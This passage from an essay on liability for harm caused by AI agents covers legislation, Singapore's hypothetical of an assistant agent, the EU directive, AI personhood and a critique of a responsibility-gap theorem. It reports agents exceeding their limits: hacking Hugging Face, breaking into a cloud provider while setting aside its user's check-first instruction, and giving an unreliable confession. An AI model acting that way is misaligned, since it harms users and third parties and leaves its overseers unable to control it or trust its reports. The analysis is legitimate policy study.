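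The developer's part of the bill fits the Hugging Face incident well. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws, so it could hardly deny knowing that they could hack. A court could then concentrate on whether its safeguards were reasonable. (A new criminal law could not apply to what happened in July, but it could apply to the next such incident.)

The operator's part is less clear, because in MeriTalk's summary the agent acts recklessly. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk, which a tool can't do under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley wrote of users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Hawley's wording makes more sense, and the wholesaler would want to know which version applies before giving an agent its passwords. The bill will lapse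 if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### A class that opens at midnight

Singapore's discussion paper is less decisive than either law but examines hard cases more closely. IMDA convened more than 20 lawyers, officials and academics, who worked through a hypothetical example in which nobody seems to have been careless.

Alice tells her assistant agent, which comes from Company Y, to check with her before any high-impact action. One night she wants it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight, but her card details are in a document held by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. The attack keeps Z offline longer and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent writes in its reasoning that it would normally ask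 Alice first, but that she is asleep and the class may soon be full.

Alice did about as much as a non-technical user reasonably could, short of staying up to watch it. The company that supplied the browser controls can argue that they worked correctly. The model's developer and Company Y had more influence over the agent's behaviour, and could perhaps have trained or tested it better. But neither had any relationship with Z's other customers, and a court might hesitate to find that they owed a duty of care to everyone their agent could conceivably reach.

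Those customers would also have to find out whether the fault lay in the model's training, Y's design or Alice's instructions. The evidence would be expensive to obtain, and the companies would hold most of it. The agent's written reasoning seems to clear Alice because it shows the agent setting her instruction aside, but it may be unreliable, like the PocketOS agent's confession. The group also disagreed about whether the harm was foreseeable. Financial loss is a foreseeable result of a badly behaved shopping agent, but some considered a cyberattack too great an escalation from booking a class. Others replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so anyone who builds or uses one accepts that risk.

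The group took seriously the possibility that victims would get nothing because everyone had been careful. Strict liability would prevent this. Victims could claim against any of several companies in the chain, or one designated company could pay them first and then recover part of the money from the others.

Strict liability ordinarily seems to reward companies for being careful. One objection was that it doesn't, because a company that tests its agents thoroughly is liable on the same terms as one that doesn't test them. But suppose company Y's agents do $500,000 of harm a year, and $100,000 of testing would reduce that to $200,000. If Y has to pay for all the harm, testing lowers its total costs from $500,000 to $300,000. The objection is much stronger if the law limits what Y pays, which the group considered as a compromise. With a limit of $150,000 a year, Y would pay $150,000 whether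 or not it tested, so it would save money by not testing.

A harder objection to answer is that strict liability usually applies to dangerous activities or defective products whose risks are fairly well defined, while an agent with internet access can do many kinds of harm to many people. A small company might not be able to afford insurance against all of these harms. The group reached no agreement on this, and the paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

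### The EU directive and the small print

The EU has chosen strict liability for only some harms. IMDA notes that the revised Product Liability Directive will cover defects in AI systems put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or link that the claimant shows is likely. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses.

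These rules on proof would have helped the drivers in Amsterdam, who could not see Uber's records. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, property damage or loss of data. Property and data used purely for business are excluded, as are purely financial losses. The directive would therefore probably not help PocketOS or Hugging Face, which are companies, the café, whose loss was a loan, or the people in Singapore's example, who lost money to identity thieves. It would apply if an agent wiped someone's family photographs or a household robot broke someone's arm.

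Between businesses, contracts often determine who pays. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest AI providers now states in its commercial terms that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the wholesaler had agreed to such terms, it might have to compensate the café and recover nothing from the platform company. The provider knows far more than its customers about how often its agents fail, but most customers lack the bargaining power to change the terms.

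The terms don't bind the café, which never agreed to them. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes another law firm warning that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators either, and that courts may question them where the vendor controlled the agent in practice. A US court let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim directly against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants. Some countries, including Singapore, also restrict disclaimers by law. And a company that relies on its terms has to produce them. Air Canada told the tribunal that its conditions of carriage protected it, but never supplied the relevant part.

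### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

Under all these rules, a person or company is legally responsible for what the agent does. A legislature could instead make the agent itself a legal person, able to own money, owe damages and be a defendant in court. This idea isn't absurd, because companies are already legal persons even though they have no minds apart from their members'.

Singapore's class example provides the best case for treating an AI agent as a legal person. If Alice, Company Y and the developer were all careful, negligence law may leave the victims with nothing. If the agent were a legal person with its own funds or insurance, the victims could claim against it without working out what each company had contributed. Personhood might also help with acts that nobody intended, since a court could consider the agent's own reasons for breaking in. List's comparison of AI systems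 with firms is also compatible with a limited form of personhood.

But present agents can't pay damages or appear in court, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out. A legislature could fix this by requiring each agent to have funds and a human representative, but it would have to decide how much money is enough. Suppose a developer gives an agent $10,000 and the agent does $1 million of harm. The victims recover 1 per cent of their losses, and the developer keeps whatever its other agents earn. Developers could then limit their liability with the argument Rivers found remarkable, that the agent is responsible for its own actions.

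Requiring enough insurance to cover the full million would protect the victims, but the legislature could just as well require the developer or operator to buy that insurance. The victims would get the same money, and nobody would have to decide whether the legal person is the model, the instance or the thread. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan reaches a similar conclusion in a paper summarised by thenote.app's *Governing agentic AI*. She argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient and that the question should be about enforcement. The Washington panel discussed an insurance scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power, but experts there said the risks would be hard to price because AI changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

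The law also uses penalties to change behaviour, but it's doubtful that they would change an AI agent's. Kolt (2026) applies the law and economics of agency to AI and warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. The kind of penalties Arbel and colleagues have in mind might eventually work on a system that ran for years and kept its own accounts. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no money and stopped running long before any court could have heard a case against them, so Hugging Face would still have had to get compensation from OpenAI.

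## A theorem on when responsibility cannot be fully assigned

In Singapore's example of the class that opens at midnight, an agent hacked into a cloud provider even though everyone who built or used the agent may have been careful. Strict liability would compensate the victims without showing that anyone deserved blame. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether such cases leave nobody responsible. In April 2026, two researchers published a theorem that is supposed to identify when they do.

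### The lift on the 34th floor

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions determine who has control. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

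A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines office lifts that adjust themselves to the building's traffic. One of them leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will eventually minimise waiting times, but it can't predict what a particular lift will do on a particular day, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed and makes errors as part of learning. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does, and that society can't realistically give such machines up.

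Current AI agents don't normally retrain themselves during a job, but their makers can't predict every step either, so much of the argument still applies. It is weakest where it infers that nobody is responsible for a failure because nobody could have predicted it. Somebody chose to sell lifts that learn by making errors, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning. Matthias also considers the reply that we can predict such machines statistically, and rejects it because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. That is true, but a manufacturer can decide whether the failure rate is acceptable without knowing which lift will fail.

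The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps can occur but thinks we needn't worry much about them. He argues that if someone's carelessness or malice led to the harm, that person is to blame, however autonomous the machine was, so a gap remains only where everyone behaved well. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this is like admitting that calamities happen while denying that they are bad. Champagne argues that we assign responsibility partly to discourage harm, so being unable to assign it is a loss by definition, and adds that engineers can't foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine will do.

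Champagne seems right that a gap is always some kind of problem, but the problem need not be large. The point about engineers assumes a very strong form of autonomy, close to free will, in which a machine's choices have no link to anything its makers did. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face lacked this kind of autonomy. They did many things nobody foresaw, but OpenAI had trained them to be persistent, chosen their tasks and left their reasoning unmonitored.

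In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. Part of Tigard's alternative is to ask who should correct the system in future, even if nobody deserves punishment for what it did. That works well in the PocketOS case, where Railway changed its deletion rules within a week. It offers less to someone who has lost money and wants to know who wronged them.

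### Many hands and no hands

Responsibility can go unassigned even in groups made up only of people. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call this a responsibility void. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and had another option that was less likely to do so. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

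Voting is a more disputed source of voids. In the wholesaler's vote with three conditions, the group sent a letter that no member thought it should send. Pettit would say that no member is responsible for such a result. Braham and van Hees disagree, because each member could have made the letter less likely by voting against all three conditions. So whether there is a void depends on whether we can reasonably expect members to vote against their own beliefs.

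Braham and van Hees prove that no decision procedure can have all three of these properties: it never leaves a void, no single person can dictate the outcome, and everyone who is responsible is responsible for the same features of the outcome. They illustrate the last property with a hiring committee that splits its votes equally among Ben, Alice and Charlie, until the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. Ben and Alice are both social choice theorists. A member who voted for Alice is therefore partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, but not for the hiring of a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie.

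They would rather accept this fragmentation than allow responsibility voids, and the café's case supports them. Whoever set the email permissions should answer for the missing check, and the platform company should answer for a system that turned a missing approval into a formality. Giving each of them a percentage of the responsibility for "the letter" would be less informative.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding the responsible person among many contributors the "problem of many hands". *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the responsibility gaps attributed to AI come down either to this problem or to collective agency, depending on what sort of agency we think AI has. We face the problem of many hands if we keep looking for responsible individuals; otherwise, we have to accept that a group can be responsible. Pettit calls a case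 in which a group is responsible but none of its members are a problem of "no hands". In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider it too quick to conclude that such cases occur.

The reduction fits PocketOS well, since a company stood behind each contribution and the agent added little to the list of contributors. It fits Singapore's example less well. The usual problem of many hands is that we can't tell how much of the wrong each person did, but in Singapore's example we could know exactly what everyone did and still find that no person did anything wrong. Llorca Albareda would then have to say that Alice, the companies and the agent form a responsible group, although they share no goals or procedures beyond booking a class.

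A gap can also be partial. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as a possible case, in which several people are responsible but their combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. The new theorem is an attempt to calculate the size of such a shortfall.

### The loop and its scores

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) draw people and AI agents as points joined by arrows that show whose output influences whom. Their theorem concerns feedback loops with at least one person and one AI agent. In their hospital example, a diagnostic model passes its findings to a second model, which recommends a treatment. A physician reviews the recommendation and sends updates back to the first model.

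| Function | The hospital loop |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The physician's latest update reaches the diagnostic model |
| Decision | One model makes a diagnosis and the other selects a treatment |
| Execution | The physician acts on the recommendation |
| Control | The physician can reject it |

Each AI agent gets two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy, x, is the weight of the agent's own policy in its behaviour, as opposed to a policy aligned with its human supervisor's. Epistemic autonomy, e, measures how independent its beliefs are:

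e = 1 − I(agent's beliefs; supervisor's beliefs) / H(agent's beliefs)

Here H is the uncertainty about what the agent believes, and I is how much of that uncertainty disappears once we know what the supervisor believes. If a tenth of it disappears, e is 0.9.

The product x × e is meant to be the share of an agent's behaviour that nobody else can foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga take the smallest such product among the AI agents in the loop and call it Λ. They state four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome, where ρᵢ is party i's share.

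| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only a party with a causal effect (CE) on the outcome can have a share | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0 |
| Foreseeability | A party's share can't exceed κᵢ, the probability of the outcome given what that party did and knew | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ |
| Non-vacuity | At least one party has a substantial share | Some ρᵢ ≥ τ, a fixed minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 | Σρᵢ = 1 |

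The AI agents can have shares too, so the theorem doesn't depend on ruling out responsible machines.

The proof considers an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so by the first axiom only they can have shares. A lemma shows that no member's foresight κᵢ exceeds 1 − Λ, so by the second axiom no member's share does either. If the loop has |C| members, their shares add up to at most |C| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which the shares cannot reach when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C|, a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. The contradiction doesn't depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

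For the hospital's loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. If both models scored 0.9 on both kinds of autonomy, Λ would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each member's share would be at most 0.19 and the total at most 0.57, leaving at least 0.43 of the responsibility unassigned.

| Loop of three | Λ | Highest share for each | Highest total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, with the paper's scores | 0.175 | 0.825 | 2.475 | 0 |
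| Trading firm, with the paper's scores | 0.621 | 0.379 | 1.137 | 0 |
| Hospital, with all scores at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Tibebu and Shemtaga invented the scores for their examples, and nobody has yet estimated them for a working system. They conclude that an organisation above the threshold has to reduce the agents' autonomy, give up the first two axioms, or give up the last two.

Even below the threshold, the result may not be very reassuring. With the paper's own scores, the physician's share can't exceed 0.825, so at least 0.175 has to go to software that can't apologise or pay. If shares could go only to people, a loop with one person would leave some responsibility unassigned whenever Λ is above 0.

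### Is a probability a sensible ceiling on blame?

Someone drives home drunk along a quiet road, with a 1 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian, and kills one. The driver acted alone and should surely bear all the responsibility, but the foreseeability axiom limits the driver's share to 0.01 and leaves the other 0.99 unassigned.

In general, these axioms allow a person who acts alone to be fully responsible only for outcomes that were certain. The axioms can therefore conflict even when there is no loop and no AI, which contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that systems without loops between people and AI are governable at any level of autonomy. The wholesaler's system had no such loop between Monday's instruction and Friday's report, but if everyone involved thought a wrongful demand unlikely, their ceilings could easily add up to less than 1.

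The drunk driver example also undermines the claim that full assignment is always possible below the threshold. To prove that claim, Tibebu and Shemtaga need the ceilings to add up to at least 1. They take this from a legal test of causation, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. That test doesn't involve anyone's forecasts, so it can't guarantee what the forecasts add up to.

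Two of the sources cited for the axiom support something else. One is proportional liability, under which a defendant pays according to the probability that it caused a harm. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a factory's fumes caused someone's illness, the factory might pay 30 per cent of the cost. That figure is the probability that the fumes caused an illness that has already occurred, not how likely the illness looked beforehand.

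The other is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which requires only that the person could have acted differently. Braham and van Hees's account does better here. The driver could have removed the risk by taking a taxi, and is therefore responsible even though the death was unlikely.

### Little information is not low probability

Even if we accept the ceiling, the proof has another problem. It depends on everyone's foresight being low, which is inferred from how little the members of the loop know about one another. But someone who knows nothing about a particular case may still know how often something happens. Suppose 90 per cent of the hospital's treatment plans run over budget, almost regardless of what anyone in the loop does. Anyone who knows that figure can expect an overrun with a probability of 0.9. Each of the three members then has a ceiling of 0.9 instead of 0.19, so each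 could take a third of the responsibility.

The missing term appears in the paper's own appendix. In a preliminary proof about pairs of agents, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this bound:

κ ≤ P(outcome) + √(CI/2)

P(outcome) is the usual rate of the outcome, and CI measures how much information a party has about it. A party with little information will therefore make a forecast close to the usual rate, whether that rate is low or high. If CI is 0.02, the square-root term is 0.1, so foresight is at most 0.11 for an outcome that happens 1 per cent of the time but can reach 1 for an outcome that happens 90 per cent of the time. The final bound omits the usual rate without explanation.

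The full proof for loops uses a different argument but contains a similar mistake. In the example with scores of 0.9, other parties can predict the tenth of a model's behaviour that follows the human-aligned policy. They can also predict the tenth of the remaining 0.9 that is based on beliefs they share, for a total of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. This total is correct only if every other prediction is wrong. But a guess about a coin toss is right half the time, and if a model recommends the same drug to nine patients in ten, a stranger who always guesses that drug will be right nine times in ten.

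The lemma has another gap when the loop contains only one AI agent. It limits that agent's foresight by the agent's own scores, as though the agent had to guess its own private beliefs.

The conclusion may still hold for rare outcomes, and most disasters are rare. But the ceilings would then be low mainly because the outcome was unlikely, as with the drunk driver, and the loop and the agents' autonomy would matter much less. We could instead count only the foresight someone has beyond knowing the usual rate, which is closer to Matthias's view that statistics don't help. That would lower the ceilings, but it would also excuse a manager who knowingly ran a process that harmed nine customers in ten but couldn't tell which nine it would harm.

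### What the threshold measures

The paper's second definition of the executive score, a formula, doesn't match the first. The formula gives the share of an agent's actions that its supervisor would rarely or never choose. An agent that works all night without supervision and does exactly what its supervisor would have done scores 0. For a loop of three to cross the threshold, every AI agent in it would need a score above 0.67. Its supervisor would then rarely or never choose at least two-thirds of its actions, and a hospital would presumably stop using such an agent.

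The size of the loop has a stranger effect. Here is what happens when Λ stays at 0.81 and the loop grows.

| Members of the loop | Threshold | Highest total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0 |

Under the theorem, each new member can take another 0.19 of the responsibility without lowering the ceiling for the others, so adding members makes it easier to assign responsibility in full. The problem of many hands suggests the opposite. In reality, an outcome that depends on more unpredictable agents should be harder to foresee, which would lower everyone's ceiling.

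Tibebu and Shemtaga could reply that 1 − Λ is only an upper limit, so larger loops may also leave some responsibility unassigned. The impossibility proof would still hold, but the threshold would no longer separate the systems that allow full assignment from those that don't. The reply would also undermine their advice that organisations can keep more autonomous agents by avoiding small loops. A hospital could follow that advice by routing the work through three more employees who pass it on almost unread. Each could then take up to 0.19 of the blame, which would make all three moral crumple zones.

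The paper's claim that transparency can't solve the problem is true only because the paper holds the scores fixed. If better logs lowered one model's epistemic score from 0.9 to 0.7, Λ would fall to 0.63, the highest total would rise to 1.11, and full assignment would be possible. The paper counts this as a reduction in autonomy, although the model could still do everything it did before.

### People outside the loop

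The proof assigns no share of responsibility to anyone outside the loop, because it concerns an outcome that outsiders can't affect. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such an outcome always exists, since an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the members respond to one another. But an outsider can change what the members are responding to, just as turning up a thermostat warms a room without changing how the heating system works.

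This matters because a model that gives outsiders no causal effect rules out, by definition, several of the best candidates for responsibility in the earlier cases. Uber's engineers chose the one-second delay long before the crash in Tempe, and Railway designed its tokens before the agent at PocketOS started work, so both were outside any loop.

### Three thousand simulated groups

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the threshold on 3,000 random groups of five people and five AI agents. Every group above the threshold that contained a suitable loop had responsibility left over, and no group below it did. But the program calculated the leftover share as 1 − |C| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C|, so the test could not have produced a different result.

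In another experiment, the scores averaged about 0.83, and between 6.9 and 27.2 per cent of the groups failed, depending on how large a share the non-vacuity axiom required. Those percentages also depend on the scores the researchers chose to generate, so they don't indicate how many real systems would fail.

Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the simulations check only whether the model is internally consistent. The simulated agents never forecast anything, so the experiments could not have exposed the problem with common outcomes. A better test would be to run a real loop many times, ask each member to forecast the result, and check whether the forecasts stay below 1 − Λ.

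### Which axiom the law gives up

Suppose the hospital loop with scores of 0.9 causes a patient $1 million in harm, and the company that runs each model owes that model's share. The axioms would cap what the physician and the two companies owe at $190,000 each, leaving the patient $430,000 short. Three familiar legal rules avoid this shortfall.

| Rule | What happens | Axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|
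| Strict liability | A company pays the full $1 million for a defect it had little chance of foreseeing | Foreseeability |
| Vicarious liability | The physician's employer pays for the physician's mistake, even if the employer did nothing to cause it | Attributability, and foreseeability with it |
| Joint and several liability | The patient can collect the full $1 million from any of the three | Completeness, and here foreseeability as well |

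Vicarious liability breaks two axioms because, in this model, a party with no causal effect on an outcome also has no foresight of it. Joint and several liability makes each of the three parties liable for the whole harm, so their shares add up to 3, although the patient can collect only once. This protects the patient in full without dividing the liability into shares that add up to 1. That division comes later, if the party that paid seeks contributions from the other two. Tibebu and Shemtaga nonetheless cite the rule as evidence that the law requires responsibility to be allocated in full.

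Courts used all three rules long before AI agents existed. This counts against the paper's opening claim that every accountability framework in history has assumed an identifiable individual with enough causal involvement and knowledge to bear responsibility.

Society can also accept that some responsibility belongs to nobody. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because a sandstorm hides a hole and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and the public bears the cost. Society could likewise pay the patient the missing $430,000 from a public fund without deciding that anyone deserved blame for it, although Tibebu and Shemtaga call unassigned responsibility a "governance void". Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome such gaps, for instance when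 a machine relieves people of a choice in which every option is terrible.

Another possibility is to assign the remainder to the group. Beckers and Teubner's *Human-Algorithm-Hybrids as (Quasi-)Organisations?* proposes treating people and algorithms as a collective actor when their actions are too intertwined to separate. Tibebu and Shemtaga also suggest giving shares to coalitions, and note that the impossibility disappears if the requirement is only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. But a physician and two models have no common funds, so the hospital or the companies would have to pay, much as they would under existing rules.

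Blame is harder to transfer than a debt, because an employer can pay for a physician's mistake without being guilty of it. For blame, completeness seems the easiest axiom to give up. If two people independently poison the same cup, each is fully to blame for the death. Chockler and Halpern's scores for causes don't add up to a fixed total either. And if everyone did all we could reasonably ask, there is no blame to divide, even though the patient still needs compensation.
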